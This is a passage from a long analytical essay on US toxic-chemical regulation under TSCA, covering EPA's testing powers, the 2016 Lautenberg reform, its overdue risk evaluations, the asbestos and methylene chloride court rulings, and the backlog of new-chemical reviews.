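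Industry representatives also argued that EPA already had the power it needed, because it could order companies to hand over existing studies and then write test rules for whatever was missing. According to GAO, EPA officials answered that this meant writing two rules instead of one, and that the first alone could take months or years. They were right that the process was slow, but this doesn't excuse the agency for so rarely using its power to collect existing studies.

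EPA passed up at least one fairly easy opportunity to collect safety data. In 2005 GAO recommended that EPA require companies to send it copies of the safety data they were giving to Canada and the European Union. Industry representatives had no objection, and the extra cost would have been small. EPA replied that it might be more prudent to collect information aimed at its own priorities. EPA had too little data for that to be a reasonable answer.

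There is other evidence that EPA could have done more under the same law. GAO complained in 1990 that the testing program had no overall objectives or strategy. By 1996, according to Goldman, the agency had sped up to about 65 testing actions a year. Her figure is hard to verify. She counted actions on 550 chemicals in total, but EPA's database showed 263, and Roe and colleagues could not explain the difference. If even part of the increase was real, the law had allowed a faster pace than EPA's earlier one.

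Confidentiality was the least important reason, because EPA could see what companies had submitted. But it made the lack of testing harder to notice. Production volumes were unknown or kept secret by companies for half of the 40 industrial chemicals that the National Research Council studied, so outsiders could not tell whether these were minor or major products.

In 2005 GAO suggested that Congress let EPA require tests whenever companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and testing was necessary, without EPA first having to make a finding on risk or exposure. Congress did not act on the suggestion. In January 2009 GAO added EPA's handling of toxic chemicals to its list of government programs most in need of reform. By then, EPA had issued test rules for about 200 chemicals, only slightly more than it had four years earlier.

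## What did the 2016 reform change for existing chemicals?

In 2016 Congress gave EPA a general duty to review existing chemicals and a timetable for doing so, both of which the 1976 Act had lacked. The new law, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, amended TSCA and was signed by President Obama on June 22. Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses by 2012. After he died in 2013, David Vitter, a Republican, and Tom Udall, a Democrat, continued his effort, as Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) recount in *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished*.

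Health and environmental groups wanted EPA to have more power. Industry came to support reform largely because of the states. Because EPA was doing so little, campaigners had turned to state legislatures, and consumers had pressed big retailers to drop certain chemicals, according to *A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2008, for example, Washington State told its officials to list chemicals of high concern for children. Bergeson and Engler (2026) argue in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that this patchwork of state laws probably did more than anything else to make companies want a national law. Their firm advises chemical companies, so they are well placed to know.

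In the resulting bargain, EPA got more power to demand data and restrict chemicals, and companies got limits on what the states could do.

### Three steps, each with a deadline

EPA first decides whether a chemical is a high or low priority, a step called prioritization. A chemical is high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk, given its hazards, its uses, how much of it companies make and how many people are likely to come into contact with it. It is low priority if EPA has enough information to conclude otherwise. If EPA can't tell, it must make companies supply the missing information, then decide within 90 days of receiving it.

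A high-priority chemical goes straight into a risk evaluation. EPA has six months to publish the scope of the evaluation and three years to finish it, with one possible six-month extension. The agency must consider people who are unusually exposed or susceptible, such as workers, children and pregnant women. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and issue the final rule within two years. Marrapese and colleagues put the limit for all three steps at seven years.

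Congress also barred EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a chemical's risk is "unreasonable". Under the 1976 Act, EPA had to weigh the cost of a restriction in that decision, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 1991. EPA might therefore have found no unreasonable risk from a solvent that harmed workers if the solvent was expensive to replace. EPA now considers cost only when it chooses the restrictions. A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report had recommended keeping these two decisions separate.

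Manufacturers pay fees that cover part of the cost of the evaluations. They can also ask EPA to evaluate a particular chemical.

States generally can't impose new restrictions on a chemical while EPA is evaluating it. These limits on states become lasting once EPA issues a rule or formally finds no unreasonable risk. However, many older state laws remain in effect, and states can apply for waivers.

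### Choosing the first thirty

Congress told EPA to begin with ten chemicals from the TSCA Work Plan, a list the agency had created in 2012 by using a published scoring method to narrow more than 1,200 chemicals to 83. A 2014 update listed 90.

The scoring was fairly clear, but how EPA chose seven of the 83 chemicals to assess first was not. EPA said only that it had considered "a number of factors", and some chemicals with the highest scores were left out. Issues in Science and Technology complained that nobody outside EPA could reproduce the choice or rule out political motives.

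The 2016 Act required EPA to choose ten chemicals to evaluate, and EPA named them that December. They included asbestos and several solvents that scientists had studied for decades, such as trichloroethylene (TCE) and methylene chloride. EPA had already published assessments of some uses of these two solvents. Starting with well-studied chemicals was sensible because evidence was already available, but it did little for chemicals that nobody had studied.

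EPA named the next twenty in December 2019. At least half had to come from the Work Plan, and EPA took all twenty from it. Seven were chlorinated solvents, five were phthalates (used mostly to soften plastics) and three were flame retardants. The others included formaldehyde and 1,3-butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

The choice relied heavily on existing data, partly because the Act tells EPA to prefer chemicals that earlier reviews have linked to cancer, poisoning or persistence in the environment. Congress let EPA require tests to set priorities, but barred it from demanding a standard minimum set of data on every chemical for that purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA has to look at the existing information on each chemical and ask only for what is missing.

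The restriction spares laboratory animals and avoids pointless tests. But it also means EPA cannot routinely require the kind of basic data that the voluntary High Production Volume Challenge collected on more than 2,000 chemicals and use it to set priorities. Someone has to notice a chemical without data before EPA can require tests on it.

### Does "low priority" mean safe?

For years, industry and environmental groups broadly agreed on what prioritization was for. EPA would start by sorting the chemicals in commerce, quickly and provisionally, into three groups: those of concern, those of little concern and those that needed more data. In *The perverting of prioritization*, Denison argued that two bills then before Congress had turned this sorting into a way of avoiding regulation.

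Under both bills, EPA would have had to set priorities using existing information, however poor, and states could not have imposed new restrictions on chemicals labeled low-priority. The House draft would have overridden existing state restrictions on those chemicals as well. The Senate bill would also have blocked new state restrictions on high-priority chemicals, long before EPA had finished evaluating them. Denison pointed out that manufacturers would then want the evaluation to take as long as possible, since until it ended they could keep selling the chemical without new state or federal restrictions.

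Companies had some reason to want a low-priority label that would bind the states. They had asked Congress for uniform national rules, and a federal finding of low concern does little for them if a state can ban the chemical the following month. Denison replied that few states would regulate such a chemical if they trusted EPA's process. I think he had the better argument, because industry had long insisted that decisions on chemicals should wait for a full risk assessment, and a low-priority label would not have involved one.

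The final Act mostly follows Denison's view. EPA can demand new data, it needs sufficient information to label a chemical low priority, and that label alone does not override state law. The pause on state action during an evaluation also ends when EPA's deadline passes, even if the evaluation is unfinished.

None of the low-priority chemicals has been through a full risk evaluation, but some people still treat the label as a clearance. Marrapese and colleagues, for example, describe these chemicals as having met TSCA's safety standard. This has hardly mattered so far, because EPA designated only the twenty low-priority chemicals that the Act required, in February 2020, and has added none since. Five of them are gluconic acid, a mild acid related to glucose, and its close derivatives. GAO complained in 1990 that nobody kept a list of chemicals that did not need testing, and EPA's twenty designations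 now provide one.

### Few test orders, and late ones

Since 2016, EPA has been able to order the tests it needs for an evaluation without first making the findings and issuing the rule that the old law required. However, it must explain why an order is better than a rule or a consent agreement.

EPA was slow to use its power to order tests. In early 2020 it ordered tests on C.I. Pigment Violet 29, one of the first ten chemicals, but it issued no orders for the twenty chosen in 2019 until January 15, 2021, when it ordered tests on nine of them. (This was five days before Biden took office, though Bergeson and Engler credit his administration.) In March 2022 it ordered a second round of tests on eight of the nine. The evaluations were due that December, or in June 2023 with the extension, so a long animal study ordered in the second round could not have finished in time.

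Companies challenged three of the second-round orders on several grounds, including that EPA had not shown it needed the data. They also sued over orders for PFAS, and Bergeson and Engler think the companies largely won. In one of those cases, EPA decided the company had done enough and dropped the remaining tests.

These orders and the five under the PFAS strategy cover at least 15 existing chemicals in ten years. In the old law's first 33 years, EPA issued test rules for about 200 chemicals, or roughly six a year. EPA has therefore used the quicker orders on fewer chemicals a year than the slow rules they replaced. The count of 15 may miss a few chemicals, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

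### Evaluations finished and overdue

By the end of June 2026, EPA had started 38 risk evaluations and finished 22. The table draws on the detailed list kept by Beveridge & Diamond:

| Chemicals | Started | Finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten, chosen in 2016 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Twenty high-priority, chosen in 2019 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Requested by manufacturers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Five high-priority, chosen in 2024 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
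| Total | 38 | 22 | 16 |

The first ten risk evaluations were due no later than June 2020. EPA completed several of them in the second half of that year and another in January 2021, but it did not finish the part on old uses of asbestos until December 2024.

EPA did much worse with the next twenty evaluations, finishing none by the extended deadline of June 2023. Community groups sued, and EPA agreed to a court-enforceable schedule, with six evaluations due by the end of 2025. EPA met that deadline, announcing its evaluation of 1,3-butadiene on December 31, according to Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* (2026).

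Another eleven risk evaluations were due in 2026. EPA finished the first in May. It covers 1,2-dichloroethane, a liquid that manufacturers use mainly to make vinyl chloride. American companies make or import 30 to 40 billion pounds of the liquid a year. EPA found an unreasonable risk to workers from 15 of the chemical's uses, but none to consumers or the general population (National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026)).

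The other ten have a deadline of December 31, 2026. By the end of June, EPA had published drafts for three of them. It released two more, on August 27 and September 2, and took comments on the September 2 draft until November 3, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026). That left about eight weeks to address the comments and issue a final evaluation. EPA has asked the court for extensions before and may do so again.

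Rushing to finish the old evaluations could leave EPA with too few under way. The Act requires at least 20 at any time, and EPA had only 16 in June 2026. If it finishes the ten that are due and starts no others, it will have at most six. Draft scopes for the five chemicals chosen in December 2024 were also due within three months, but by June 2026 EPA had published only the one for vinyl chloride.

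### How long would the minimum pace take?

If EPA keeps 20 evaluations going and each takes the full three and a half years, it will finish just under six a year:

20 ÷ 3.5 = 5.7 evaluations a year

EPA's actual record is 22 evaluations in the ten years after the Act passed, or 2.2 a year. At these two rates, the Work Plan and the active part of the TSCA Inventory would take:

| List | Number of chemicals | At the legal minimum | At the actual pace |
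|---|---|---|---|
| Work Plan (2014) | 90 | 16 years | 41 years |
| Active Inventory (2021) | 41,000 | 7,200 years | 18,600 years |

The active Inventory covers chemicals that companies made or processed between 2006 and 2016. The exact count was somewhat over 41,000.

The figures for the Work Plan assume that EPA evaluates nothing else. If only half of its evaluations were of Work Plan chemicals, the smallest share the law allows, finishing the plan at the legal minimum pace would take about 32 years instead of 16. If EPA finished every evaluation in three years, the 16 years would fall to 13.5. The actual pace looks slow partly because the program had to start from nothing. If EPA completes all ten evaluations due in December, its average will rise to about three a year.

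EPA itself singled out the Work Plan chemicals as needing assessment, but at the current pace some will wait decades for it.

The figure of 7,200 years shows only that full evaluations can't be the main way of dealing with the whole Inventory. It isn't a forecast. EPA shouldn't spend three years on each of 41,000 chemicals, since many are probably harmless or rarely reach anyone, and the Act doesn't limit how many EPA can call low priority. EPA could also evaluate similar chemicals together, as it did in part with the five phthalates. Even for some chemicals that do present a risk, the money might do more good elsewhere. Issues in Science and Technology cites a 1995 study that found rules to prevent injuries were more than 100 times as cost-effective as rules on chemicals.

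I worry more about how few chemicals EPA has sorted at all. In ten years it has picked 35 for evaluation and set 20 aside as low priority, together about 0.1 percent of the active Inventory. The quick first pass that Denison described would have covered the rest, but the Act sets no deadline for such a pass.

### One rule, three methods

EPA evaluates a chemical under its "conditions of use", the circumstances in which people make, use or dispose of it, or foreseeably might. The evaluation of 1,3-butadiene covered 30 of these conditions. EPA found that 11 contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk, in each case because workers breathe in the chemical. Successive administrations have disagreed about how to turn findings like these into a risk determination.

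The 2017 rule, from the first Trump administration, suggested that EPA could leave some conditions of use out of its risk evaluations. Environmental groups sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court declined to rule on that point but told EPA to include continuing "legacy" uses, such as asbestos already in buildings. In its early evaluations, EPA made a separate finding for each condition of use.

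The Biden administration's 2024 rule required EPA to cover every identifiable condition of use and reach a single finding on the whole chemical. EPA also could not assume that workers wore protective equipment.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration proposed reversing all three changes. A year later, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride and the risk finding behind it, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision*. According to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026), the court held that TSCA requires separate findings and that EPA may not assume workers go without protective equipment when the evidence indicates they use it. EPA sent its final rule to the White House budget office on November 4, 2026, and the review could last until February.

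A chemical that is dangerous in an open degreasing tank may be harmless in a sealed reactor, and separate findings for each use let EPA tell the company running the reactor so. But a worker may be exposed to the same chemical on the job, at home and in the local air. Use-by-use findings can easily miss that the total exposure is unacceptable, because each exposure could be acceptable on its own.

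Separate findings also affect state law. If EPA finds that a condition of use poses no unreasonable risk and then also issues a formal order, states generally lose the power to restrict that use, so more of these findings would mean more limits on the states.

The dispute over protective equipment is harder. Ignoring respirators that workers do wear exaggerates the risk. But Marrapese and colleagues point out that if EPA finds no unreasonable risk because workers wear respirators, it is unclear whether EPA would have to require the respirators or could leave that use out of its rule. In the second case, the finding of safety would depend on a precaution that the rule did not require. I would count the equipment only where some rule already makes employers provide it.

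The reversals also create work. EPA finished evaluating 1,4-dioxane, a solvent, in 2020 and added a supplement in 2024. In 2025 it said it planned to revise the evaluation again and expected the revision to take another one to two years. It has also reopened its risk calculations for formaldehyde a year after completing that evaluation.

### The defenders and the critics

Marrapese and colleagues, who are also industry lawyers, think the reform has largely worked. By their count, EPA has completed regulations for ten existing chemicals since 2016, compared with one in the previous forty years. It has another 42 under some form of review, a record. It has also moved the names of 1,109 chemicals from the confidential to the public part of the Inventory.

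The contrast with the old law is real but somewhat overstated. The Congressional Research Service lists several earlier restrictions, including limits on chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans and on hexavalent chromium in cooling towers. Five of the ten new regulations also did not depend on the evaluation process. They cover persistent chemicals that build up in living things, which Congress told EPA to restrict through a faster process.

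Bergeson and Engler call the results uneven and put much of the blame on four administrations with different ideas about science and law. They want Congress to amend the Act again. Beveridge & Diamond, another law firm, reports that EPA "continues to fall further behind" its legal deadlines.

These accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in what they compare the program with. The defenders compare it with the forty years before 2016, and almost any activity would look like progress next to those. I think the deadlines are a better standard because Congress wrote them for this program. EPA missed them for all twenty chemicals it chose in 2019. But the lawsuit over those delays did help. EPA had finished only three of the twenty by the end of November 2025, and it finished seven more between December 2025 and May 2026, six of them just in time for a court-ordered deadline.

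## What happens once a chemical is found to be dangerous?

Once EPA finds that an existing chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it has to write a rule restricting the chemical, and companies or campaigners can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit has twice thrown out most or all of a broad EPA ban, first on asbestos in 1991 and then on the solvent methylene chloride in September 2026. Both substances had killed people, and scientists had studied them for decades. EPA lost because the judges did not accept its reasoning from the evidence to the restrictions.

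### The 1989 asbestos ban

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers put it in brakes, cement pipe, roofing and insulation. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979. A panel appointed by the agency reviewed more than 100 studies, according to Judge Jerry Smith's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It proposed restrictions in 1986, let companies cross-examine most of its witnesses, and issued the final rule in July 1989. The rule banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996.

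EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. If it discounted the benefits, which means counting a life saved later as worth less than one saved now, the figure was 148. Dividing the cost by these figures gives an average of between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life. But the cost varied enormously between products:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
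|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, at a lower cost per life than the other bans.

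### Why the court rejected the asbestos ban

The 1976 Act told EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed seven kinds of control, from a complete ban at the top to measures such as public warnings at the bottom. The court ruled that EPA had to work up the list, starting with the costs and benefits of the least burdensome option, and could ban a product only if no milder control would reduce the risk enough.

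EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new restrictions and one with no asbestos. It had considered and rejected warning labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save.

The court also objected that EPA had not assessed the dangers of substitutes. A study EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not determine whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones. EPA did not estimate how many people might die in crashes as a result of the switch. PVC was a likely substitute for asbestos in water pipes, and EPA conceded that making PVC pipe, which involves vinyl chloride, might carry as high a cancer risk for an individual as making asbestos pipe.

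EPA based some of its benefit estimates on figures that nobody outside the agency had a chance to challenge. Where it lacked exposure measurements, it used those from similar kinds of work, but it announced this only after the hearings had closed. These substitute figures added more than a third to the total benefits and accounted for almost 80 percent of the benefits for gaskets.

The court sent the rule back to EPA but left in place its bans on new uses of asbestos and on products that no company was making or importing when EPA issued the rule.

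### Was the court right about asbestos?

The objection about substitutes is hard to answer. If the new brakes had failed more often, the ban could have killed more people than it saved, and EPA had evidence of that possibility. Companies also can't contest an estimate they haven't seen. And $72 million is a lot to spend on shingles for each life saved when the same money could save many more people elsewhere.

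The court's reading of "least burdensome" is more questionable. The statute used the phrase but did not say that EPA had to estimate the cost of every milder option. Seven kinds of control for ten products could require 70 separate estimates, each needing exposure data that EPA often lacked. The agency had already spent ten years on the rule.

The legal standard was so demanding that the court struck down the ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles along with the rest. The court called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive, and manufacturers were already fitting asbestos-free brakes to most new vehicles. But EPA had not properly considered milder alternatives, and the judges said they might have upheld this part if it had.

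The court's treatment of the benefits was also somewhat one-sided. It criticized EPA for counting only 13 years of benefits, since a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after that. It also wanted EPA to discount each death from the date of illness rather than the date of exposure. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a death avoided 30 years after exposure counts as about 0.4 of a death:

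1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ = 0.41

Discounting this way would reduce the benefits, while a longer period would increase both the benefits and the costs. When the court predicted that better calculations would make EPA's case look even worse, it mentioned the discounting but not the longer period.

### From 1991 to the chrysotile rule

The Fifth Circuit denied a rehearing in 1991 (Nakayama, 1992). EPA could still have written a narrower rule, starting with brakes for new vehicles, but it never did. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the old TSCA, which people came to regard as a dead letter. EPA is partly responsible, since the court had left it room to try again. But after losing ten years' work on one of the best-studied carcinogens, the agency had little reason to expect to succeed with a more obscure one.

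Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. EPA must now restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" so that it no longer presents an unreasonable risk. If a restriction would largely prevent a use, EPA must consider whether feasible alternatives exist.

In March 2024, EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies still imported. The ban covers gaskets, brakes, and the asbestos diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Some of these plants have up to 12 years to convert. Both industry and health groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025, EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July, leaving the ban in force while the case continued.

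### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers, degreasers and adhesives. It evaporates quickly, and the vapor can kill someone working in a small room. Long-term exposure is linked to cancer and liver damage. EPA has counted at least 88 deaths from short-term exposure since 1980, mostly among workers refurbishing homes. One of the dead was Kevin Hartley, who was refinishing a bathtub at work in 2017. The Environmental Defense Fund supported his mother, Wendy, in her campaign for restrictions, according to the group's *EPA Bans Most Uses of Toxic Methylene Chloride* (2024).

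EPA's first rule, in 2019, covered only paint and coating removers for consumers, so it would not have protected Hartley. In *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected challenges to the rule and said it was too early to decide whether EPA should also have covered commercial uses.

In June 2020 EPA finished its full risk evaluation of methylene chloride. It found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 conditions of use it examined, even though it assumed workers used their protective equipment properly. *Illegal, unscientific, and un-health protective* (Denison, 2020) still attacked the evaluation as too weak.

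The Biden administration reopened the evaluation in 2021. In 2022 EPA replaced the separate findings with a single finding that methylene chloride "as a whole chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk. It also stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment.

The 2024 rule followed from that finding. It banned 40 of the 53 uses, including all consumer uses, and allowed the other 13 under strict limits on how much of the vapor workers could breathe. The limits were far below those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace agency, as Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports:

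| Exposure | EPA's 2024 limit | OSHA's limit | OSHA's limit is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 8 hours | 2 ppm | 25 ppm | 12.5 times |
| Average over 15 minutes | 16 ppm | 125 ppm | 7.8 times |

The low limits also led to many of the bans, so if the limits were too strict, many of the bans were too. Because EPA doubted that most companies could reliably keep the vapor below 2 ppm, it prohibited their uses of the chemical instead of regulating them.

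### *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*

Two small companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the rule together with the American Chemistry Council, the main industry trade group. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule was too weak. By the time the Fifth Circuit heard the case in June 2025, the Trump administration was running EPA, and the judges asked about policies the agency had chosen not to defend (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025)).

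On September 15, 2026, the three judges unanimously threw out the 2024 rule and the 2022 finding behind it. Judge Edith Jones wrote the 44-page opinion, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*.

The court required a separate finding on each condition of use because it considered the text of TSCA clear on this point. It treated wearing protective equipment as one of the conditions under which people use methylene chloride. Companies had submitted evidence that their workers wore the equipment, and EPA had no adequate basis for assuming otherwise.

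The judges then considered what "unreasonable" means. According to Mondaq, they wrote that the word "must allow for some risk". EPA argued that the court should defer to its technical expertise. The judges replied that the statute sets the baseline for what is unreasonable, and that under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

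The court next examined the science behind the two limits. EPA had derived the 16 ppm limit from one study of 12 people, using an early sign that can precede harm rather than harm itself. It had based the 2 ppm limit on one study of rats and set aside three studies of people that seemed to cast doubt on the liver damage. The judges accepted that the human studies might have weaknesses but said EPA could not exclude them completely. They also objected to the size of the safety margins in both limits.

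Finally, the court found that EPA had neither shown that the bans were necessary nor properly considered the alternatives. It expected EPA to give more weight to costs when choosing restrictions, though it did not bring back the old "least burdensome" test. The court did not need to decide this issue, since it had already found enough reasons to reject the rule.

The Sierra Club lost on every point. It had argued that EPA should fully evaluate the risks to people living next to plants that use the solvent. The court accepted EPA's quicker screening, partly because Congress had given the agency limited time.

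### The arguments over *East Fork*

The companies had a good argument against the whole-chemical finding. In 2020 EPA had found no unreasonable risk in six uses, and the single finding in 2022 exposed those six to restriction too. If EPA thought it had been wrong about them, it could have said so for each use. The court was also right to expect an explanation for leaving out three human studies, since they don't require extrapolating from rats.

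But the whole-chemical finding can't have made much difference to the other 47 uses. EPA had found an unreasonable risk in each of them using the method the court prefers, with an assumption about protective equipment that favored the companies. The court could in principle have struck out the restrictions on the six uses and kept the rest of the rule in force while EPA explained its limits for the others. It threw out the whole rule because of its broader objections to the science.

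The ruling therefore also removed the bans on consumer products, even though consumers rarely wear respirators and OSHA's limits don't protect them. The 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers presumably still applies, because it came from a separate rule, but it doesn't cover degreasers or adhesives.

OSHA's limits are also a poor guide to what risk is reasonable. When OSHA adopted the 25 ppm limit in 1997, it estimated that a working lifetime at that level would cause about 3.6 extra cancers per 1,000 workers. Because OSHA has to set limits that employers can feasibly meet and EPA has to leave cost out of its risk findings, the two agencies should sometimes reach different numbers. Bergeson notes that the court ordered EPA only to take OSHA's standards and evidence of compliance into account, not to defer to OSHA.

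OSHA generally requires respirators for methylene chloride only when exposure exceeds OSHA's own limits, so an employee who breathes 20 ppm all day may have no respirator, even though that is ten times EPA's limit. OSHA's rules don't cover self-employed contractors, who do some of the most dangerous refinishing work. EPA would have had a stronger case if it had used evidence about workers like these instead of assuming that nobody wore protection.

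The court was right that a study can't settle how much risk is "unreasonable", because how much risk people should accept is a value judgement. EPA can't make it a scientific finding by attaching a number to it. But Congress gave no number either, and judges have no obvious advantage over EPA in choosing one. Regulating on an early warning sign makes sense when the later effect is death. In 1991 the same court had been more reluctant to judge the science itself, and left EPA to decide whether all types of asbestos were equally dangerous.

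EPA might well reach similar limits again if it weighed the human studies and explained why it found them unconvincing. Small studies of workers can easily miss a real increase in disease. The practical problem is delay. EPA first found the 47 unreasonable risks in 2020, and the reconsideration will probably take several years, according to a legal article in Mondaq.

### What happens to the other solvents?

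The parties had until October 30 to ask the Fifth Circuit for a rehearing and have until December 14 to petition the Supreme Court, according to National Law Review. As of mid-November, Jones had found no formal next step by EPA. The agency has little reason to appeal, since its own 2025 proposal would change its methods in much the same way.

Rules on three related solvents also face court challenges. The Fifth Circuit, which is bound by *East Fork*, is hearing the case on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. The Third Circuit is considering the rule on trichloroethylene (TCE), and the Eighth Circuit has paused a case on carbon tetrachloride. Neither of those courts has to follow *East Fork*, but the companies challenging the TCE rule have already cited it to the Third Circuit.

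In a brief filed that August, the California Attorney General (2026) and a group of other states had defended the TCE rule, arguing that EPA properly targeted the risk of TCE "as a whole". If the Third Circuit agrees, the two courts will have read the same statute in opposite ways, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

Other judges have faulted EPA for regulating too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the agency to reconsider its rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because it had not adequately dealt with exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* reports that the parties had asked the court not to cancel the rule in the meantime. Unlike the restrictions on methylene chloride, those on decaBDE therefore stayed in force while EPA reconsidered the rule.

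EPA is reconsidering the TCE rule anyway, and began doing so before *East Fork*. On October 14, 2026, it proposed to postpone several of the rule's bans on industrial processing from December 18, 2026, to December 31, 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule Amid Broader Reconsideration Effort*. The agency said keeping the original date could disrupt the supply of other chlorinated chemicals. Companies might have to burn waste containing TCE that they now ship to other plants for use, and there may not be enough incinerators.

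## Why do new chemicals now wait so long for review?

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA hadn't acted by the end of the review period, so unfinished reviews didn't pile up. Since the 2016 reform, EPA has had to make a finding on every notice, and the company has to wait for it even after the deadline has passed.

EPA can let a chemical go ahead without restrictions only if it finds it "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the chemical may present such a risk, or EPA lacks the information to tell, the agency must issue an order restricting it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency used to make a risk finding on about 20 percent of submissions and drop the rest from review. It now makes one on every submission, which it describes as roughly a fivefold increase in workload. That probably overstates the increase,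 because the chemicals EPA used to drop were mostly the least worrying and should take less time to review.

An order from April 2026 shows that EPA now treats missing data differently than it did under the old law. A company wanted to make two graphene oxide substances, partly as ingredients for nanomaterials. EPA was concerned about lung damage, based on similar substances, and had too little information to estimate the environmental hazard. As National Law Review's *EPA Proposes SNUR for Graphene Oxide* (2026) reports, the order forbids any release to water and any use of one substance that would let people inhale it, and it requires respirators wherever workers might breathe in the other. When EPA had a similar gap for a carbon nanotube under the old law, it didn't ask for environmental tests. The graphene order doesn't require tests, but its restrictions stay in force until EPA changes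 them, so the company has a reason to run some.

### How long is the queue?

EPA had 571 new-chemical submissions in its queue on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond. The count includes both full notices and requests for exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in low volumes.

The American Chemistry Council, the main industry trade group, counts only premanufacture notices. Its *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) puts these at 453 on May 28, of which 416 (92 percent) had waited more than 90 days and 307 (68 percent) more than a year. Its *New Chemicals Analysis* (2026) also gave 307 as the number waiting more than a year in January, so the council may not have updated that figure.

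The queue of premanufacture notices is still growing slightly. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, EPA received 154 of them and completed 135, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies. At that pace, EPA would need more than three years to work through the notices it already has, even if no more arrived:

453 ÷ 135 = 3.4 years

If EPA decided every notice in exactly 90 days, it would have only about 38 in hand at any time:

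154 × 90 ÷ 365 = 38 notices

EPA would have to complete about 290 reviews a year, more than double its recent output, to clear the other 415 or so over three years while keeping up with new ones.

Newer notices show some signs of moving faster. Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA took less than six months on average to decide 18 notices that it both received and completed in fiscal 2025. But a notice that took longer than a year could not have been among the 18, so the average is weak evidence of how long a typical new notice will take.

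### Suspended clocks and repeated assessments

EPA can extend the 90-day deadline by up to another 90 days, and a company can agree to suspend the review, which pauses the deadline. A suspension helps EPA because it must refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline. It can also help the company, because EPA might otherwise issue a stricter order based on the data it already has. The council's figures appear to count calendar days, so they are a good measure of how long companies wait but probably overstate how often EPA misses its legal deadline.

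Some of the waiting is also for companies. On April 1, 2025, EPA had 427 notices of all kinds under review:

| Stage | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA is assessing the risk | 189 | 44% |
| EPA is deciding on restrictions | 102 | 24% |
| Company has to supply more information | 55 | 13% |
| Company has to sign an order | 81 | 19% |

So companies were holding up about a third of the notices, though a company may hesitate to sign an order because it thinks the restrictions are unjustified.

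When a company sends new information after EPA has finished its first risk assessment of a chemical, staff may have to redo part of the work. In the six months to March 2025, EPA completed 178 first assessments of notices and exemption requests, and 80 reassessments. Companies could avoid some reassessments by sending better data at the start, but they may not know which data matter until they see what EPA assumed in its first assessment.

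In December 2024 EPA amended its rules for new-chemical notices, partly to clarify what companies must include. Companies filed 33 notices that month and only 27 over the next three months, possibly because some hurried to file under the old rules. Beveridge & Diamond says the changes may reduce delays, but the queue had not shrunk by June 2026, when EPA counted 571 waiting notices, the same number as on January 1, 2025. This is a weak test of the changes because many of the waiting notices probably predate them.

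### Is EPA too strict, or too short of staff?

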